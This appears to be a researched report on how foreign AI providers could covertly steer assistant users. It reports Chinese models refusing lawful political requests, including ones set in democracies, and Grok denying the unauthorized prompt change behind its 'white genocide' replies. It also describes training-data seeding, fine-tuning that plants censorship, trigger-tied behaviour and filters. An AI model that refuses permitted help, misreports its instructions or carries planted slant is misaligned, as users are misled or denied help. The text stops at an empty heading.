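# Whether a foreign AI provider could covertly steer users through a deployed assistant

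## Who stands between a foreign provider and the user

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on enormous amounts of text. Few organisations can afford to train a good one, so a bank, hospital or ministry that wants an assistant usually gets its model from another organisation, often a foreign company. That company may have to obey its government. Covert steering would mean that the company deliberately shapes the model's outputs to influence users and hides that it is doing so. As the model's supplier, it might also be able to weaken users' work or obtain their data. Most of the public argument concerns Chinese models in America and Europe, but the same question applies to a Brazilian or German agency whose assistant runs on an American model.

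Suppose a city council wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about bin collection, parking permits and damp. The provider is the organisation that trains the model and either releases it or runs it as a service. The host runs the computers on which the model answers, and may be the provider, a cloud company or the council itself. The deployer is the council, which builds the model into an assistant and offers it to residents. The residents are the users, who see the council's logo and usually have no way to learn who the provider is.

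Paying professionals can be just as unaware of whose model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A user discovered the connection by intercepting the tool's requests and finding Kimi's name in the model's identifier, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. A co-founder then conceded that the company should have disclosed it from the start.

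### How an answer takes shape

In the first and longest stage of training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. The model most readily produces the accounts of an event that are common in the training text. In the later stage, post-training, the provider trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of answer the provider prefers. This teaches the model to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and refuse some requests. Both stages change the weights.

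A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Anyone who controls it can rewrite it in a minute without changing the weights.

Suppose a resident asks the council's assistant whether the town hall will fly a flag on Taiwan's national day. The model learned its facts and phrases about Taiwan in training. Post-training affected how likely it is to answer, decline, or add a sentence about Taiwan's status. In the system prompt, the council tells it to stick to council business. If an outside company hosts the model, it can add its own instructions or run a filter that blocks or replaces the finished answer, and the council would see only the result.

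Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that restrictions in a provider's serving software apply only to the provider's own service, whereas restrictions in the model's weights remain in every copy and adaptation. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are seeing. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Bratislava, sent political questions to four Chinese models through an intermediary. Its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs when sent by different routes, because some hosts may run different model variants or system prompts.

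### Three ways to bring the model to the council

The council could point residents to the provider's own app. It could build its own assistant that calls the provider's service over the internet through an API. Or it could choose an open-weight model, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as one whose core components are public, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it.

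| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can change after release | Whether it can single out users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Every message, plus account, device and network details | Everything: model, system prompt, filters | Yes, by account, place, language or past conversations |
| Provider's service called over the internet | Whatever text the council sends, and that the council sent it | Everything on its own side of the connection | The council, easily; a resident only if the text gives them away |
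| Downloaded weights run by the council | Nothing, if the council's system keeps outside connections closed | Nothing in the copy the council holds; only later versions | Not by identity; only through behaviour trained in beforehand that reacts to the wording of a request |

Downloading the weights is clearly the best option in the table for protecting the council's data. A less obvious advantage is that the file doesn't change, so council staff can test the model for a month and know that residents will get the same one. With a remote service, the model might change after they test it. Self-hosting doesn't remove anything the provider put into the weights before release, and the same risk comes with each new version the council installs.

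Many deployers take a middle course and have a domestic cloud company host the foreign weights. Airbnb, which uses the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer service agent, told Reuters that its few China-origin models run "only through approved U.S.-based service providers". The Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), also reports the response of John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Both can be right, because Airbnb is describing data and operations, while Moolenaar's point also covers what the weights contain.

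### What a state can require of a provider

China openly regulates the content of model answers through the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content, including content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers users doing something illegal must act against them, keep the records and report that too. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. Together these articles give the state access to information about a model and a legal basis for requiring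 changes to its behaviour.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, which the public debate tends to overlook. The Measures do not oblige a provider to give a council in Leeds or Lyon the official line on Taiwan. The usual explanation for why foreigners might get it anyway is that a company that has trained one model to meet the rules at home has little commercial reason to train a second one for export. That inference seems plausible enough to be the default assumption.

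At home, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing under Article 17 if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. According to CEIAS, the provider must submit a set of 2,000 test questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved bounds. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CEIAS reports 611 registered services in November 2025, plus another 306 apps.

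The register has since doubled. On 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 services and 955 apps or functions that call an already filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator also requires live apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a user in China can in principle look up which model a local assistant uses. American users have no such right, although the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

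The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law does not mention AI, altering products or foreign users. It is still reasonable to infer that the state could use it to make a provider bias an exported model, because the wording is broad and a Chinese company would have little room to refuse. That inference is hard to check because, given the duty of secrecy, the absence of a published order is almost no evidence that none was made.

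For users outside the United States, American law raises a narrower worry, that the government can compel providers to hand over their data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid warrant or order, wherever they store it. A council in Lyon that calls an American model through a data centre in Frankfurt therefore cannot rely on the servers' location to protect its data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and has to renew periodically, goes further for foreigners. It lets the government collect foreign intelligence by targeting non-Americans it reasonably believes to be abroad, and it obliges communications providers to give whatever assistance the collection needs. A special court approves the programme's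 rules each year but not each target.

Both American statutes are about obtaining data. Neither gives the government power to dictate what a model tells a foreigner, and neither has anything like Article 4 of the Chinese Measures. It is fairly safe to read their definitions of a covered provider as including AI services, although Congress wrote them with email and cloud storage in mind. A foreign customer who fears that Washington could have answers altered has to base that fear on informal pressure or on powers outside these two laws.

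### How widely Chinese models run abroad

The best public numbers come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives (adapted versions that other people upload) were based on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

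Hugging Face (2026) itself gives a lower share, 41% of downloads over the past year, but it uses a different denominator. Lambert and Brand count only leading language models, whereas Hugging Face counts downloads across the whole platform, about half of which go to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country.

Download counts are a rough measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the totals. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one download. They also sort models by where the developer has its headquarters, which is the right way to measure who makes the models but doesn't show how many of the downloads came from inside China.

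Traffic figures come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many models and publishes the volume in tokens, the word fragments that models process. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Among the top nine models, six Chinese ones accounted for 111 trillion tokens, just over half the total, and three American ones for 19 trillion. Yicai Global warns against reading these figures as market share, because they leave out the providers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that run on a deployer's own machines. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more price-conscious than most.

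Nobody has a good count of deployed assistants. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The known cases are varied enough to suggest that many others are unknown. They include Airbnb's agent, Cursor's Composer 2, some internal tasks at the delivery company DoorDash, and a US government website that used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

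### Four claims that need different evidence

Arguments about foreign models often slide from one claim to a stronger one. It helps to hold four of them apart.

The claim that a provider could steer users is technical, and the evidence for it need not involve a foreign company. It is hardly in doubt for an app or a remote service, since whoever writes the hidden instructions can change the answers. For downloaded weights, it depends on whether training can plant behaviour that survives testing, which researchers can try on their own models.

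*A state could compel a provider to steer users covertly.* The evidence for this comes from statutes, enforcement records and what has happened to companies that resisted. Chinese law clearly lets the state shape the answers given to the mainland public. The argument that it can also shape answers given to foreigners rests on the general wording of the National Intelligence Law.

Tests can show whether a given model's outputs are slanted in a given language and through a given route of access. NIST, the American standards agency, ran such a test in 2025 and reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. Such a result holds whatever caused the slant. Liu and colleagues state that comparing models by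 country of origin cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because models from different countries also differ in training data, architecture and post-training choices.

The claim that the slant is deliberate covert steering of foreigners needs evidence of intent, and evidence that foreigners are the target. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a deliberate Chinese strategy to spread open models and make other countries depend on them, but a state could pursue that strategy without tampering with any answers. Better evidence would be an order, an internal training instruction, testimony from a former employee, or answers that tilt further for foreign users than for mainland ones. Compliance with home-market rules could not easily explain that last pattern. CEIAS's comparison by language points, if anything, the other way. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese official framing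 dominated 59% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. That is roughly what one would expect from models adapted to satisfy a domestic censor, though it would also fit an effort aimed at Chinese speakers abroad.

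## How political slant enters a model or its service

If the council's assistant tells a resident that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, the claim could come from the training data, post-training, a filter around the service or the system prompt. The resident sees the same words in each case, but the source determines who could have caused them and whether the council could get rid of them by running the weights on its own machines.

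| Entry point | What goes in | What comes out | Who can do it | How fast it can change | Travels with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages, news, books | A fluent tilt, often stronger in one language | The provider, by choosing text; outsiders, by publishing a lot of it | Months, with the next model | Yes |
| Post-training | Example answers and rewards | Stock official answers, refusals or a change of tone on chosen topics | The provider, or anyone who retrains the weights | Days or weeks; hours for a small model | Yes |
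| Service filters | Word lists and automatic classifiers | Blocked, cut-off or replaced answers | The host | Minutes | No |
| System prompt | Written instructions | Whatever the model will do on request, including raising a topic nobody asked about | The host or the deployer, sometimes a single employee | Minutes | No |

Many assistants also search the web while they answer. The pages they retrieve can slant an answer much as training data does, but a new page can affect answers the same day it is published.

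### Training data

Governments that control their media publish large amounts of free text, which AI providers need to train models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies on whether that text reaches models and changes their answers, reported in *State media control influences large language models*. They began with China, where they could trace particular articles to the state. Their reference collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

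They looked for this material among 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset compiled from web crawls. For each pair of documents, they counted the five-word sequences and took the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 0 when the documents share no sequence and 1 when the counts match in proportion. They treated a similarity of 0.2 or more as a sign of copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) met that threshold, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread to other parts of the web.

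OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what their models had memorized. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each, and checked whether it produced something very close to the real ending. Five commercial models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. This is good evidence that the models had seen the state-coordinated text in training.

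Neither result shows that the text changes a model's answers. Showing that requires an experiment, which Waight and colleagues ran. They took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy was trained on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged its answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy,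 the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on the full set of scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

The unscripted news is an important comparison because almost any Chinese-language text might make a model more favourable towards China. Scripted text had a further effect beyond that of unscripted news. The size of the effect is harder to generalise to commercial models, because the scripted articles came last in Llama's training and models tend to be influenced more by what they were trained on last. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

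If the mechanism operates in commercial models, the same question should get a friendlier answer about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers after translation into a common language, which hid the language of the prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for answers from GPT-4o and 88.2% for answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus, and both were higher than the figures for the same companies' smaller models. Several of the models also gave friendlier answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but not about Britain or the United States.

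Questions written by researchers can be artificial, so the fifth study used 822 real prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model still showed the difference between the languages.

The sixth study went beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The country's media probably supply much of a model's training text in that language. Waight and colleagues gave four commercial models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in the national language and in English. Where press freedom was low, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where it was high, there was little difference or a slight tilt the other way. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced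 English as the comparison, but disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the home country.

This last result is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from free ones in many other ways. Taken together, the six studies are still convincing evidence that state control of media already tilts models. But they can't show how much of ChatGPT's friendliness in Chinese comes from government scripts and how much from what Chinese speakers write themselves, which censorship also shapes. The main audits ran between November 2023 and early 2025 on models that are now old, but Waight and colleagues keep a companion site with replications on more recent ones.

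OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave answers that flattered the Chinese government, although neither company had any evident wish for them to do so. Waight and colleagues call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional". A pro-government tilt by itself is therefore weak evidence of covert steering, even when the provider is Chinese.

Government-controlled outlets also supply a growing share of the state media text available for training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media pages in web crawls that developers use to train models. They counted as state media everything from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government mouthpieces such as Russia's RT. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent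 publishers blocked the crawlers.

The 93% is a share of state media pages, and state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it counts the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media are a bigger worry in small languages, where they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of the state media pages in each language. A provider that collects all the Uyghur text it can find will take in a lot of government material.

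### Outsiders who seed the web

Unlike most state media, the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, apparently isn't aimed mainly at human readers. It ran about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites produce no original content and recycle material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people visit the sites, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

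NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded in March 2025 that the network's real audience is chatbots, and that it is "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" they use (quoted in Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. The figure spread widely, as did the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic.

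Later evidence is much less alarming. University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes a Harvard audit that put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. It found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The Harvard and NewsGuard tests were both small and used different questions. The Harvard figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see, because NewsGuard built its questions from false stories that the network had already spread. NewsGuard's higher figure may still be about right for someone who asks about an obscure rumour that no reliable outlet has covered.

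The two tests also don't show whether Pravda's articles have changed any model's weights, because a chatbot with web search can repeat a planted story it has just found. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says the articles end up in training data. That is likely, given how providers collect text, but a chatbot's answers can't establish it.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a search returns propaganda. They gave four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, along with articles from the state media of the countries involved. Articles from one claimant's media shifted answers towards that claimant, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Retrieval from state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the researchers deliberately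 supplied the state media articles, the experiment measures how much retrieved propaganda affects a model's answers but does not measure how often models retrieve it in ordinary use.

Some developers have started to filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and knew of no earlier model built this way. If Russian propaganda spreads as the Chinese scripts did, with most copies on sites that belong to neither the government nor the press, blocking sites by name will miss most of it.

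An outsider who seeds the web with slanted articles has less control over a model than its provider does. The Kremlin can publish millions of articles, but it can't choose which ones OpenAI keeps in its training data or how post-training changes the model. A provider can choose the training data, test the model, and adjust it until it gives the answers the provider wants. Evidence that seeding works poorly is therefore no reason to think a provider would fail.

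### Post-training

Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o on questions about China, and R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts. Both models were presumably trained on plenty of Chinese web text, so the gap suggests that DeepSeek either used a very different mix of training data or did something else that shifted R1's answers.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found strong signs of political slant in DeepSeek's R1 model. They collected politically sensitive questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. About 97% of the censored answers were stock statements of the official Chinese position, and the others were plain refusals. The slant was in the released weights, so it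 persisted when people ran R1 on their own machines.

R1 normally writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored. It also summarised and translated articles on the same forbidden subjects with no sign of censorship. If R1 had simply absorbed a pro-government view from its general training text, one would expect that view to colour its reasoning and summaries too. Because the censorship appeared only with direct questions, it seems much more likely to have come from training on example answers.

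A comparison of DeepSeek's own models supports the same conclusion. The company's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the same questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's cloud. They had chosen the questions because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the contrast, though probably not enough to explain all of it. Six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs censored 0.3% or less, so a model with R1 in its name doesn't necessarily censor as R1 does.

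A few training examples can teach a model to censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 worked examples meant to improve a small Qwen model's reasoning. After retraining with 30 censored answers, the model censored its responses to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, and with ten identical refusals, 98.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a buyer who checked only standard benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship.

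The retrained model also began to censor other sensitive Chinese topics that the added examples hadn't covered, and it answered some ordinary science questions without its usual reasoning. A provider would need to train the model more carefully to keep the effect narrow. Training can also tie a behaviour to a particular trigger, which makes the behaviour much harder to find.

The training run needed four graphics processors and a public dataset, so anyone who adapts an open-weight model and uploads the result can add a political slant, not just the original provider. If the council's contractor downloads one of the many adaptations of Qwen and finds a slant, it may have come from Alibaba or from someone else who retrained the model later.

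### Filters around the service

A model's weights determine only part of what users see in the provider's own app. Naseh and colleagues noticed that official chat websites blocked many questions that the downloaded models answered. The clearest case was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. They observed this difference but didn't measure its size for QwQ or R1.

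Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, identified where the blocking happens. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each company's servers to compare what the server sent with what appeared on screen.

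All five services blocked some questions before the model wrote anything, and all five checked the answer as the model produced it. Three could also block between a web search and the answer. When asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a correct reply naming Xi Jinping, but the page then replaced it with a content warning. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app similarly displayed the model's account of the Tiananmen massacre and then deleted it.

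Companies add this second layer because trained refusals are unreliable. A language model picks its words partly at random and may write something forbidden in reply to a harmless question, which a firm that answers to a Chinese regulator can't risk. The filters blocked questions on arrival very consistently, but their check on finished answers caught only 29 of 349 questions in all five runs. Strictness also varied widely between companies under the same law. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 question versions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14.

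Ablove and colleagues repeated the test from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no difference in the services' blocking. This is consistent with companies extending their domestic system to everyone, and gives no sign of special handling for foreign users in those three places.

A filter that deletes text in front of the user is a poor tool for covert steering. The search step could steer users less visibly, because the host decides which pages the model reads. Baidu-Chat returned a Baidu link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's search results came from the news platform of its parent company, ByteDance. Commercial self-interest is enough to explain both figures, and Google has a similar incentive. A host that wanted to favour a government's outlets could use the same control, and the user would see an ordinary answer with ordinary-looking links.

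Neither the filters nor the search step travels with the weights.

### The system prompt

The best-documented case of someone deliberately slanting a live assistant involves an American company. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Someone asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports another case, in which a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

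xAI's explanation came late the next day. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, as Gizmodo reports. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) adds that an xAI employee made it. The company admitted that the change had got round its review process for prompts and promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out, so whatever controls it put in place after February hadn't worked.

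This account comes from xAI, which didn't name the employee, and nothing in it suggests that a government was involved. But the episode is clear evidence that someone with access can add a political slant without retraining the model. One person changed a few lines of text, and a political claim appeared in public answers to people who had asked about baseball.

People noticed the instruction because it worked so badly. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa and asked for a slight preference between two accounts, it would have produced no absurd replies to share. Asking the chatbot didn't expose the instruction, because Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the claim when the news channel CNBC asked, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI has since promised to publish Grok's system prompts,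 which is useful if the published text is the text in use, but an outsider can't easily confirm that.

With downloaded weights the provider can no longer write any of these instructions, and that power passes to the council's staff and contractors.

### Working back from an answer to its cause

A single question can occasionally reveal two of these mechanisms. When DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, it gave the Chinese government's position. Asked in English, it produced a detailed 662-word analysis that disappeared seconds later. The Chinese answer probably came from the model's weights, and the deletion almost certainly came from a filter.

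It is usually harder to tell whether slant comes from the model or the service. DeepSeek's interface showed no warning when the service blocked a question on arrival, so Ablove and colleagues needed the decrypted traffic to distinguish these blocks from refusals the model had learned.

A stronger slant in answers to foreigners would be evidence of deliberate steering. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chat model gave acceptable answers to five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, infers deliberate optimisation to spread Beijing's narratives among English speakers. But the other two models Ko cites for this, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, each differed between the languages by only one question. The scoring also counted refusals and filter errors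 as failures, along with answers that used official phrasing.

A filter alone could produce such a gap, because a longer list of forbidden phrases in English would lower a model's English score whatever it had learned in training. Ablove and colleagues found that the filter on Qwen's website blocked two of their three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, while the service usually answered both in Chinese. For open-weight models, running the same ten questions on a downloaded copy would show whether the gap comes from the weights or the service.

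## What tests of political answers have found

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing. If the council's assistant won't discuss the Tiananmen massacre, the resident can look it up elsewhere. With state-aligned framing, the assistant gives a fluent answer that advances a government's official account without saying so, and a reader who is new to the subject has little reason to doubt it. Researchers first studied refusals, which a simple program can count, and have only recently measured framing on a large scale.

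### Refusals and missing facts

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked most of the models each question 100 times because a model's answers vary between attempts.

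When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The researchers then checked whether the answers contained the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the GPT models, at about 8%, so this result reflects DeepSeek more than Chinese models in general.

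Some of the wrong answers may be due to ignorance, since models often make things up about people they have little information on. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer is hard to explain by ignorance and is a clear case of state-aligned framing. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and it left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

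These percentages are a poor guide to current models, because seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the Human Rights Watch reports stop in 2022. The differences between topics are more useful today. Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or look up, and the Chinese models refused far fewer of them. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for customers with different tastes, they would probably refuse both kinds of question about equally often. Switching to English also lowered refusals, but by much less than the gap between the Chinese and American models.

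A model can also refuse questions that a deployer wouldn't think to test. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### The same request in Beijing and Atlanta

A high refusal rate might only mean a model is cautious. A paired-prompt test can check this by changing one feature of a request and comparing the answers. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, so Beijing and Shanghai became Washington and Atlanta, or Kingsport and Fairhaven. They sent the requests in English to ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

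| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

When a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi gave a practical framework. When the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. This is strong evidence of politically conditioned output, meaning output that changes with a political feature of the request, whatever the cause. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference, because it would have affected the Canadian request too.

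The Chinese models refused 24% of the lawful requests set in foreign democracies, while the American models refused none. This matters to foreign deployers because a council's assistant built on one of these Chinese models could refuse to help a resident with a petition against parking charges, even though the request has nothing to do with China.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often allow criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together to act. Half of the requests therefore asked for help organising other people, and the other half asked only for help researching or writing something alone. Half of all the requests supported the government, and the rest opposed it.

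The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests to act alone, a difference of 27 points. Opposing the government added 15 points to the refusal rate, but the models still refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. For matching non-political activities, the difference between organising and acting alone was only 8 points, so the word "organise" can't account for much of the 27-point difference.

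The refusals don't perfectly match Chinese censorship practice. The models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than the earlier research would suggest. Three of the four Chinese models would classify the requests instead of carrying them out, and these three could tell such criticism from mobilisation, correctly labelling it as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company unsure of the rules may refuse too much because refusing too little is riskier. I think this describes the incentives correctly, but their experiment can't confirm it.

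In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad shrank from about 62 points to about 20. The models neither helped nor refused in 23% of their Chinese answers, against 2% in English. In these answers, they sent the user to official channels or hedged so much that they gave little help. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates how often these models withhold help in Chinese.

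Averages by country are much less reliable than these paired results. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they shuffled the country labels among the models, about a quarter of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points. Reported gaps in refusal rates between Chinese and American models can therefore depend heavily on which models were compared.

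### Slant in answers that look complete

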